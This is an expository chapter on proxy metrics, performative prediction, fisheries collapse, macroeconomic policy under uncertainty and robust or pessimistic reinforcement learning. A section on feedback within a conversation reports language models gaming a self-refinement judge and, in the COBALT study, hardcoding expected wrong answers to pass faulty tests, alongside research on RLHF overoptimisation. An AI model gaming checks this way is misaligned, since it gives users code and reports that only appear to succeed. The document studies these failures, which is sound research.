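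A proxy acts as a sensor for the goal, so feedback from the proxy alone can't correct the gap between the two. Suppose a dieter who wants to lose fat expects to lose 10 kg but loses only 6 kg, of which 2 kg is muscle. The dieter then checks the scales every week and eats less until the full 10 kg has gone. If a third of the loss is still muscle, the dieter has lost 6.7 kg of fat. The model error, which is the difference between expected and actual weight loss, has fallen from 4 kg to zero. The proxy gap, which is the difference between weight loss and fat loss, has grown from 2 kg to 3.3 kg because the additional weight loss also included muscle.

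In the fishery, taking a share of the stock reduces the model error and also happens to close the proxy gap. At a discount factor of 0.95, the manager's model values the catch at about 2,800, but its true value is about 2,370. The model error is therefore about 430, compared with 809 under the fixed quota. The proxy gap falls from 647 to zero because the community's goal differed from the catch only in counting the loss of the stock, and the stock now survives. If the community also cared about seabirds, a rule that responded only to the weight of fish would do nothing to protect them.

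Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a planner using a camera-based world model can exploit errors in both the model and the reward. Outside a specially equipped laboratory, a robot also has to judge its own success from the same camera images. A robot putting an apple on a plate can correct its grip if a new image shows the apple slipping. But if the apple is in front of the plate and only looks from the camera's position as though it is on it, the robot can't see the error and so won't correct it.

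## When actions shape the data the model learns from

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records show a correct prediction. Retraining the bank's model on those records reinforces the prediction, even though the higher rate helped cause the default.

Acting on a medical prediction can make it come true or prevent it from coming true. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe doctors who see a high predicted risk of death, withdraw life-saving treatment and so cause the death. A high predicted risk of readmission can instead lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A model retrained on the results might then rate such patients as low-risk, and the hospital might stop the care that was working.

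### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on those data:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

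A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model.

Suppose a newspaper forecasts attendance at a yearly festival. A thousand people come regardless of the forecast, and each person in the forecast attracts c more, because people like a crowd. So if the forecast is θ thousand, average attendance is 1 + cθ thousand. Each year, the newspaper's new forecast is the average attendance under its previous forecast.

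| Year | Forecast, c = 0.5 | Attendance, c = 0.5 | Forecast, c = 1.1 | Attendance, c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

At c = 0.5 the forecasts settle at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. At c = 1.1 every extra thousand in the forecast brings 1,100 more people, so attendance stays ahead of the forecast and both grow without limit. (A real festival would run out of people.)

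Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to converge. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model, where the distance moved is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

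ε < γ/β

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the festival forecasts converge when c is between −1 and 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can fail when the ratio εβ/γ equals 1. At c = −1, for instance, a high forecast keeps people away, and the newspaper's forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1.

Sometimes there is no stable model to converge to. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so no forecast is stable. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), strong performative effects can also make a stable model PPAD-hard to compute, which means nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

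Even when retraining converges, it can leave the forecaster overconfident. If the newspaper estimated attendance from a sample, an error in one forecast would change the next year's attendance, and therefore the next forecast. At c = 0.9, the forecast's variance eventually reaches 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 times that from a single sample. A standard 95% confidence interval would then contain the stable forecast only about 61% of the time. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive corrections for this accumulated error. They found that ordinary intervals were too narrow in several experiments, including one with a program that selects which language-model responses to sample and then learns from them.

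### A stable model can be the worst one

In the festival example the stable forecast is also optimal, because the forecast affects only the average attendance and not how much it varies. A stable forecast may not be optimal when the forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In one version, forecasting a 0.5 + θ chance of heads makes the real chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the real chance once announced, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% makes the real chance 77%. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

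Someone paid for low performative risk would therefore announce 83% and nudge the coin. If the goal is accurate information, performative risk is an imperfect proxy.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is not too sensitive to the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that this can guarantee little by constructing problems in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, by an arbitrarily large margin.

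A ferry company can illustrate their construction. It runs θ sailings a day, up to a maximum of 10. More frequent sailings attract more passengers, so each sailing carries 0.75θ people, who pay 1 unit each. The day's costs are θ²/2. With 10 sailings, the company takes in 75 and spends 50, for a profit of 25.

The company doesn't know that passengers respond to the timetable. It treats 7.5 passengers per sailing as a fact about the route and maximises 7.5θ − θ²/2, which gives 7.5 sailings a day on average. Each sailing then carries 5.6 passengers, so the company cuts the service again. Every revision removes another quarter of the sailings, until almost none are left.

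The only stable timetable has no sailings. The real profit is 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ², so this timetable is also the least profitable, and the most profitable is the one the company started with. The model's error shrinks towards zero as the company cuts sailings, because the model correctly predicts that a ferry that rarely sails will carry few passengers. The same thing happens whenever the response is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, running ferries loses money, so the company is right to stop.

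To escape, the company has to learn how passengers respond. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a method that tries out varied choices, fits a simple model of the response, and then picks the best choice by that model. The result is worse than the optimum by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The statistical error comes from limited data, and halving it typically takes four times as much data. The misspecification error comes from using the wrong kind of response model, and no amount of data removes it. A wrong model may still be worth using, because the error can shrink much more slowly without a model. Lin and Zrnic cite a method that assumes no model of the response, and halving its error with nine parameters would take about 1,000 times as much data.

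### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A bank that refuses every applicant from some district never finds out whether they would have repaid. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone acts as well as their beliefs allow, and those beliefs match everything they observe but may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The bank could discover a mistaken belief by making a few loans.

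Trying more actions does not help someone whose model rules out the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Suppose the feedback has no effect, and each performance is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. If the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one, the next performance will be on average 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism.

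This is regression to the mean, but the instructor's model assumes that a student would repeat the last performance if nobody said anything. Under that assumption, the explanation that fits the results best is that criticism works and praise backfires. The instructor therefore becomes too critical and sees more of the same evidence with every new class.

Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs include only the possibilities in the player's model that come closest to the real distribution of outcomes. They measure closeness by KL divergence, with more weight on actions the player takes more often. Players who learn by Bayes' rule and act on their beliefs may never settle down, but if they do, they settle at such an equilibrium.

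### Inflation and the Lucas critique

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from the economist Thomas Sargent, whose 1999 book on American inflation asks how a government learns from the effects of its own policy. Unemployment depends only on *surprise* inflation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.8 × (inflation − expected inflation) + random shock

The figures are percentages, and the 5 and 0.8 are illustrative. The public understands the policy, and its inflation forecasts are correct on average. The government wants to keep the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment low. It does not realise that expectations matter, so it fits a straight line relating unemployment to actual inflation.

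Suppose the government starts by aiming for zero inflation. Random shocks push inflation up or down a little, and each unexpected point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.8 points. The fitted line for unemployment is therefore 5 − 0.8 × inflation, and the government calculates that 2.4% inflation would be the best compromise. Once it adopts that policy, the public comes to expect 2.4% inflation, and average unemployment returns to 5%.

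| Inflation policy | Fitted line for unemployment | Policy that looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 − 0.8 × inflation | 2.4% |
| 2.4% | 7.0 − 0.8 × inflation | 3.4% |
| 3.4% | 7.7 − 0.8 × inflation | 3.8% |
| 4.0% | 8.2 − 0.8 × inflation | 4.0% |

Refitting the line leads the government away from zero inflation, the best policy, until it settles at 4% inflation with unemployment no lower. By then the government believes that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 8.2%, and its line fits the data well.

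Robert Lucas made the general point in 1976, in what economists now call the *Lucas critique*. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes the relationships in the model. In the example, the line fitted at 4% inflation predicts 8.2% unemployment under a policy of zero inflation, but unemployment would actually be 5% once people expected the policy to last.

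Goodhart had published a similar warning a year earlier, that regularities collapse when they are used for control, but Lucas identified a specific cause. He wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and to derive people's behaviour from that. This helps only if the economist describes the preferences and expectations correctly. A government that wrongly assumed people always expect last year's inflation would still mispredict the effects of a policy change.

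### A stock index that hides a collapse

The same kind of mistake can destroy the fishery even when the manager has the growth rate exactly right. The manager now knows that r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 kilotonnes, and takes the best share, 20% of the stock each year. But nobody counts the fish directly, so the manager estimates the stock from *catch rates*, the amount a boat catches in an hour of fishing.

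Catch rates can stay high as a stock shrinks, because many fish gather in dense groups and skippers know where to find them. Fisheries scientists call this *hyperstability*. Suppose the catch rate follows the square root of the true stock N, and the manager has scaled the index to be right for an unfished stock:

indicated stock = 1,000 × √(N/1,000)

When the real stock falls by half, the indicated stock falls by only 29%. At a real stock of 250 the index reads 500, so the manager's 20% is really 40%. The stock could hold steady only where its growth equals the catch:

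0.4N(1 − N/1,000) = 0.2 × 1,000 × √(N/1,000)

With s = √(N/1,000), this becomes s(1 − s²) = 0.5. The left-hand side is at most 0.385, so no stock size satisfies the equation. The catch always exceeds the growth, and the fish are gone in about 25 years.

| Year | Indicated stock the manager expects | Indicated stock | Real stock | Catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
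| 5 | 613 | 732 | 536 | 146 |
| 10 | 536 | 601 | 361 | 120 |
| 15 | 513 | 482 | 232 | 96 |
| 20 | 505 | 319 | 102 | 64 |
| 24 | 502 | 79 | 6 | 16 |

For more than 13 years, the index is higher than the manager expected. By the time it first falls below the expected level, only about 270 kilotonnes remain.

Refitting the model during those years makes things worse. In year 5 the index is falling by 32 a year while the fleet catches 146, so the stock seems to be growing by 114 a year before the catch is subtracted. For an indicated stock of 732, that implies a growth rate of 0.58. A manager who trusted this estimate would replace the correct growth rate with a wrong one and raise the share of the stock caught from 20% to 29%.

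Taking a slightly smaller share, 15% of the indicated stock, would have let the real stock settle at 424 kilotonnes and yielded 98 kilotonnes a year, almost the maximum. However, if a bad winter took the real stock below 250 kilotonnes, the same rule would wipe it out. With the real stock at 250, the index would read 500, which the manager regards as the most productive size.

### The northern cod

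The cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador is the best-known real case. Canada took control of most of these fishing grounds in 1977 and aimed to let the fleet take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. During the 1980s, government scientists estimated the stock partly from research surveys and partly from offshore trawlers' catch rates, which stayed high. Inshore fishers complained that their catches were poor. By the end of the decade, new assessments showed that the stock was far smaller than scientists had thought and the fleet had been taking much more than the intended share. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, when very little of the stock remained.

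Rose and Kulka (1999) found that the trawlers' catch rates rose as the cod declined, because the remaining fish crowded into a shrinking area. These catch rates resemble the square-root index but were, if anything, more misleading.

The analogy is incomplete, though. The research surveys had pointed to a smaller stock, but officials gave them too little weight. A perfect index also would not have solved two other problems. When the scientists did recommend deep cuts, ministers made smaller ones to protect jobs, and crews threw away small fish that never appeared in the records.

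Researchers have also disagreed about how much of the decline fishing caused. Hutchings and Myers (1994) blamed overfishing and rejected environmental explanations. Others have pointed to unusually cold water around 1990 and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. The stock stayed low for decades after large-scale fishing stopped, which suggests that conditions in the sea mattered too, although badly depleted stocks can recover slowly for other reasons. These accounts are partly compatible, since misleading catch rates help explain why managers allowed such large catches, and cold water or hunger may explain why the final fall was so fast.

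### Feedback within a single conversation

A language model can also respond to data that its own earlier output produced, without any retraining. It writes an answer, receives feedback, and uses that feedback to revise the answer. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when these revisions improve the feedback but make the result worse when judged against the real goal.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested this with essays. One copy of a language model acted as judge, commenting on and scoring an essay using a human-written rubric. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay in response. The cycle began with a human-written essay and was repeated five times. Over these rounds, the judge's scores diverged from those of human readers. The study suggests that as the two copies shared more context, they came to misread the rubric in the same way, which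 would mean the author was learning what scores well from a judge that made the same mistakes.

Program tests can also mislead a model if some of them are wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, inserted incorrect tests into programming problems and showed models the result of one failed test after each attempt. In one example, a model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests and both correct public tests, but failed two incorrect public tests. After seeing one of the incorrect tests, the model changed its program to satisfy it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both openly available and commercial models made this kind of mistake.

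Some of this may not count as reward hacking, since a programmer who mistakenly trusted the tests would also change the program. But some models wrote the expected wrong answer directly into the code or broke the stated rules of the problem, which is harder to excuse. Chen and colleagues reduced these failures by adding conversations with wrong tests to the training data, so that models learned to defend correct programs. They still describe the remaining failures as a significant obstacle to trusting coding assistants.

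### Retraining the reward model

Developers of language models often repeat reward-model training and optimisation, each time with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. Each version of the language model therefore determines which answers the next reward model learns from. Repeating the process could lock in mistakes, or it could correct them by collecting judgements on the answers that the last reward model overrated, much as DAgger corrects a policy where it goes wrong.

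To find out, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). As in the 2022 experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large reward model stood in for human judges. It had 7 billion parameters, while the proxies had 70 or 160 million and the language model had 410 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

Retraining reduced overoptimisation, mostly in the first three rounds, but some remained after the fourth. In the first round, the stand-in judge's score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the judge's score stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between it and the proxy's score had narrowed.

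The benefit depended on what each round inherited from the last:

- **Comparisons.** Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave better results than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies.
- **Language model.** Starting again from the original language model in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

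It makes sense to keep the old data but discard the old policy. Comparisons of bad answers remain useful because the next reward model can learn from them to score such answers lower. A language model that has learned to produce those answers is harder to repair, partly because long training makes its output less varied, leaving fewer alternatives for a better reward model to favour. However, starting afresh loses whatever the last round did well. Starting from a blend of the original and latest models gave steady improvement but could not fix the most badly overoptimised runs.

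The models were small, and the stand-in judge applied the same standard in every round. Human judges' standards might change if they got used to the style of a model whose answers they saw every day.

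## Acting cautiously when the model is uncertain

Suppose inflation is 2 points above a central bank's target, and the bank's best estimate is that each point added to the interest rate takes 1 point off inflation. A bank that trusted this estimate would raise the rate by 2 points. But if the true effect is stronger or weaker, the resulting error in inflation grows with the size of the rise. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) asked how this should change the best action.

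### Brainard's rule

Let x be the gap that the bank wants to close, u the size of its action, and b the effect of each unit of action. The bank believes that b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The action leaves a gap of x − bu, and the bank wants the average squared gap to be as small as possible:

average of (x − bu)² = (x − u)² + σ²u²

The first term is the cost of doing too little on average. The second is the cost of uncertainty, which grows with the action because u multiplies b. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives −2(x − u) + 2σ²u = 0, so

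u = x/(1 + σ²)

The table shows the result for a gap of 2 points. With σ = 0.5, the best action is a rise of 1.6 points, which is 80% of the rise that a planner with no uncertainty would choose. Doing nothing would leave a squared gap of 4.

| Standard deviation of the effect | Best action, as a share of full action | Average squared gap, full action | Average squared gap, best action |
|---|---|---|---|
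| 0.1 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 16.00 | 3.20 |

Caution gains almost nothing when the model is nearly right, which agrees with the earlier result that acting on the best estimate loses little if its error is small. At a standard deviation of 1, full action is no better than doing nothing.

Uncertainty does not change the rule if the action has no effect on how large that uncertainty is. For example, a possible jump in oil prices adds the same variance to inflation whatever the bank does. Barlevy (2010) stresses this point in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* because people often remember Brainard's result as a general case for caution. Central bankers still appeal to Brainard's result, including the governor of the Reserve Bank of India in 2026, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?*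 (2026).

Under this rule, the bank falls short of its target on average. If it can act again, it closes 80% of the remaining gap next time, so the main drawback is delay. Delay matters more when conditions change quickly. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy with high inflation under a rule that moves interest rates gradually and one that moves them at once. The gradual rule kept unemployment steadier in the expected case, but the faster rule did better when a recession struck because it cut rates sooner.

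### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

In Brainard's basic example, the error in b is unrelated to other shocks. Suppose instead that rate rises tend to work best at times when some other shock pushes inflation up. If c is the covariance between b and that shock, the same derivation gives

u = (x + c)/(1 + σ²)

With x = 2, σ = 0.5 and c = 1, the best rise is 2.4 points, which is 20% more than a planner with no uncertainty would choose. The larger rise acts as a hedge because its effect tends to be stronger than expected when inflation is higher than expected. If the covariance were negative, the best rise would be even smaller than under Brainard's basic rule.

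Uncertainty about how long shocks last can also favour stronger action. Suppose each month's shock is ρ times the previous one plus a new random part with a variance of 1. The bank sees only the previous shock before it acts, and offsets a share a of it. The average squared gap is then

1 + (ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²)

The bank thinks ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A planner who treated the midpoint as certain would offset a share of 0.7. The table shows the average squared gap above the unavoidable 1.

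| Share offset | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.211 | 0.132 |
| 0.77 | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| 0.82 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.085 |

Persistent shocks build up, so underreacting to them does more harm than overreacting, and the bank should lean towards the higher value of ρ. A bank that minimises its average loss offsets about 0.82, and one that guards against the worse of the two cases offsets about 0.77. Barlevy argues that this asymmetry causes the strong response, and that the response would arise even without special attention to the worst case.

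Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, reaches a similar conclusion for inflation. The unknown share of today's inflation that will persist multiplies whatever inflation remains, so bringing inflation down early also reduces uncertainty about the future. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to caution to work by Craine in 1979 and lists several later models that confirm it. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, applied the idea to the euro area and found that high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices justified raising rates earlier. Uncertainty about most other parameters still favours caution in Söderström's model, so a planner has to know which part of the model is uncertain.

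### Designing for the worst case

Brainard's rule requires a probability distribution for b, and planners who don't understand their environment may have no good way to choose one. They can instead use *robust control*, which means choosing the action with the best worst-case result across a set of possible models.

Barlevy explains the idea with a puzzle about a hiker who wakes up in a dense forest, exactly one mile from a straight road, with no memory of its direction. The hiker could walk one mile and then follow a circle around the starting point, which could take up to 1 + 2π ≈ 7.28 miles. The route with the shortest worst case reaches the road within about 6.40 miles, and choosing it requires no opinion about which directions are likely.

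In the bank's problem, suppose the effect b could be anything between a lower limit and an upper limit, both positive. The loss is largest at one of the limits, and the best action makes the two losses equal:

u = 2x/(lower limit + upper limit)

If b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the bank should act as if b were 1. If it lies between 0.5 and 2.5, the bank should take 67% of that action, and if it lies between 0.2 and 1.2, 143%. Worst-case design can therefore lead to weaker or stronger action, depending on whether the range extends further above or below 1. Several early applications in economics recommended stronger action, and some economists took this for a general property of the method.

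The rule changes abruptly when b might have the wrong sign. If b could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.99, the bank should act in full, but if b could be anywhere from −0.01 to 2.01, it should do nothing. Near this boundary the two actions have almost the same worst case, although their results differ greatly if b is close to 1. Barlevy thinks this is a fair reason for some people to dislike the method.

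The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent let the whole probability distribution vary around a benchmark model. In one version of their method, an imagined opponent chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected loss minus θ times the KL divergence from the benchmark. To do this, the opponent multiplies the benchmark probability of each outcome by exp(loss/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the benchmark gives a 1% chance of a loss of 10 and otherwise no loss. The planner then acts as if the chance of that loss were 7% at θ = 5 and 60% at θ = 2.

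The result depends heavily on θ, and no theory sets its value. One way to choose it is to exclude models that past data would clearly reject. The economist Lars Svensson objects that very unlikely models can still determine the policy. Barlevy replies that planners who can't assign probabilities can't call a model unlikely either. Garga and colleagues chose to weigh risks by subjective probabilities in their paper for the Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy review, and noted that robust control is sensitive to the planner's assumptions about the worst case.

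### Robust decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* extends worst-case design to a sequence of decisions. For every state s and action a, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set* U(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of the average V(next state)]

The planner starts with any guess for V and applies this update repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. The inner minimum is often easy to compute. For example, if U contains every distribution within a total variation of δ from the estimate, the worst distribution moves probability δ from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. If the true dynamics are in U, the policy's real value is at least the calculated value.

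In the earlier disease example, a fishery yielded 100 kilotonnes a year until the stock collapsed. Suppose the manager doesn't know the yearly risk of collapse, and that a smaller fleet would catch 60 kilotonnes a year with no risk. At a discount factor of 0.95, the smaller fleet's total discounted catch is 60/0.05 = 1,200 kilotonnes.

| Highest yearly risk in the set | Worst-case value of the large fleet | Robust choice |
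|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,681 | Large fleet |
| 2% | 1,449 | Large fleet |
| 3% | 1,274 | Large fleet |
| 4% | 1,136 | Small fleet |
| 10% | 690 | Small fleet |

If the real risk is 1%, a manager whose set allows a risk of 4% loses 481 kilotonnes of value, or 29%, by guarding against a higher risk than the real one. Larger sets make policies overly cautious in this way because the guarantee covers every model in the set, however implausible.

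Sets built from data can be large, and a general-purpose set makes the manager much more cautious than one built around the danger that matters. Suppose an action has ten possible outcomes and the manager has observed it 1,000 times. Under a standard bound, the set must extend to a total variation distance of about 0.07 to include the true distribution with 95% confidence. The set then includes a distribution that moves all of that 7% to the loss of the stock, which lowers the large fleet's worst-case value to 858. But if the stock never collapsed in those 1,000 observations, a direct calculation limits the yearly risk of collapse to about 0.3% with the same confidence, and the large fleet is worth at least 1,892.

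The worst-case update also assumes that the sets for different states and actions are independent, a condition called *rectangularity*. Suppose all the fish have moved either north or south, and a boat in the right place catches 10 tonnes. A skipper who alternates between the two grounds will average 5 tonnes a trip. But a rectangular set allows both grounds to be empty, so a skipper who plans for the worst case would prefer any other work worth more than nothing. Dropping the assumption avoids this mistake, but nobody knows a fast way to solve the general problem without it.

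*Minimax regret* is a less cautious criterion. It minimises the largest possible regret, which is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible under the true model. If the disease risk lies between 0 and 10%, the largest regret is 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 for the small fleet and 1,200 − 690 = 510 for the large one. Minimising the largest regret therefore means choosing the large fleet, whereas maximising worst-case value means choosing the small one.

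### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program must learn a policy from old records without trying anything new, so it can't discover by experience that its model is wrong about an untested action. Two methods from 2020 deal with this by lowering the predicted value of actions on which the records contain little data.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues designed MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation), which subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

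penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated model error

If the estimate is at least the true total variation, and λ is at least γ times the largest difference in value between two states, the penalised value never exceeds the real value. In the disease example, if the model omits a 1% risk, the required penalty is 0.95 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 19 kilotonnes a year. This lowers the predicted value from 2,000 to (100 − 19)/0.05 = 1,620, just below the real value of 1,681.

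The guarantee also limits how much value MOPO can lose through pessimism. The chosen policy's real value is at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty the model predicts for that other policy. MOPO can therefore do about as well as good policies that stay where the model is accurate, but it may miss good policies that go elsewhere.

MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, replaces the gradual penalty with a fixed cutoff. It trains several dynamics models and marks a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the planner's model, every unknown pair leads to a low-reward *absorbing state*, which the program can never leave. How much reward the planner loses by avoiding unknown pairs depends on how soon the best policy would reach one. With steady rewards and a discount factor of 0.95 per year, 77% of a policy's value comes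 after year 5 but only 8% after year 50.

Both methods did well in simulation. Yu and colleagues used records of HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, learning to run to train a policy that would make it jump while running. MOPO scored 4,017 on average, compared with 1,809 for the best attempt in the records and 2,971 for MBPO, a similar method without a penalty. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO scored 14. MOReL had the best score on 12 of the 20 combinations of robot and dataset in one of its main comparisons. Later methods have scored higher than both on the standard benchmarks. Results for methods like MOPO also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty and the length of the imagined sequences.

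The guarantees don't fully cover the programs that people run. MOPO's theory requires an upper limit on the model's error, but the program uses a group of neural networks' estimates of the uncertainty in their own predictions. If the records contain no cases of disease, all the networks may predict with high confidence that none will occur. Disagreement between models is useful for deciding where to collect more data, as RENEW does, but models can agree and still be wrong. In the camera-based planning tests described earlier, novelty scores of a similar kind barely distinguished failing plans from working ones.

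### Failure with a perfect model

If these methods work by guarding against model error, they should perform better with a more accurate model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the simulator's exact dynamics, and the performance of existing methods of this kind collapsed.

The cause is how the programs learn values. Like MBPO, methods such as MOPO simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. They estimate each state's value from its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Some states can be reached only at the last simulated step. The program uses their values to update those of earlier states, but it never simulates what happens after them, so it never corrects their values. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states.

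Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true value of every state is 10. If the program's initial estimate for an edge-of-reach state happens to be 50, it estimates the value of the preceding state as 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46, and the error spreads to earlier states in the same way. Because the policy is trained to reach states with high estimated values, it steers towards these edge-of-reach states. A program that could act in the real environment would soon visit them and correct its estimates.

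The penalty for uncertainty hides the problem when the model is learned, because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data and the networks' predictions differ there. With exact dynamics, the uncertainty is zero, so the penalty disappears and the inflated values dominate. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been correcting for this problem rather than for errors in the dynamics. Their method trains several estimates of value and uses a low one where they differ, and it keeps working as the dynamics model improves.

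The objection applies to methods that combine short model-generated sequences with this way of learning values. It doesn't refute the theorem behind MOPO, which assumes full-length sequences. It applies less to MOReL, which generates long sequences and is designed to end them where its model becomes uncertain. But a good benchmark score for a penalised method is weaker evidence about model error than its designers believed.

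### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that applies pessimism to whole world models. The agent starts with a list of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen level β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

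For example, suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and only the last predicts that some new fishing gear will destroy the stock. At β = 0.95 the agent keeps the first three models, which have a total probability of 0.98, and ignores the fourth model's prediction. At β = 0.99 it keeps all four and avoids the gear if another policy has a better worst case.

Such an agent might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent can hand control to the mentor and learn from what follows. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even one its designers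 couldn't have described in advance.

Both results assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is on the agent's list of possible environments. No real computer could run the calculation for a rich enough list, and nobody has shown that practical approximations keep the guarantee. The agent also needs a mentor who doesn't cause the disaster first. The proof is useful mainly because it precisely defines caution about unknown dangers.

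### Robustness as regularisation

Planning for the worst case at every step is slow, but in some cases a simple penalty gives the same answer. Suppose the estimated catches at two grounds are 10 and 9 tonnes, and the errors in the two estimates can be any pair whose squares add up to at most 4. If a skipper goes to the first ground with probability p, the worst-case average catch is

10p + 9(1 − p) − 2√(p² + (1 − p)²)

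The last term comes from choosing the errors that hurt this policy most. It is also an ordinary regularisation penalty, larger for policies that concentrate on one action. Always going to the first ground guarantees 8 tonnes, while going there 69% of the time guarantees an average of 8.18 tonnes.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove this equivalence for whole decision processes. The penalty depends only on the policy when the rewards are uncertain, but it also depends on the values of the possible next states when the dynamics are uncertain, because errors in the transition probabilities matter only if some of those states are better than others.

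A single penalty therefore can't suit both kinds of error. If the predicted reward is 1 kilotonne too high, the loss is 1 kilotonne in that year. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the loss depends on how much the possible next states differ in value, and is zero if they are all equally valuable. If a collapse would take away 100 kilotonnes a year for ever, the loss is about 9 kilotonnes a year at a horizon of 10 years and 99 at a horizon of 100. A penalty tuned for errors in the reward will be far too weak for errors in the dynamics when the horizon is long.

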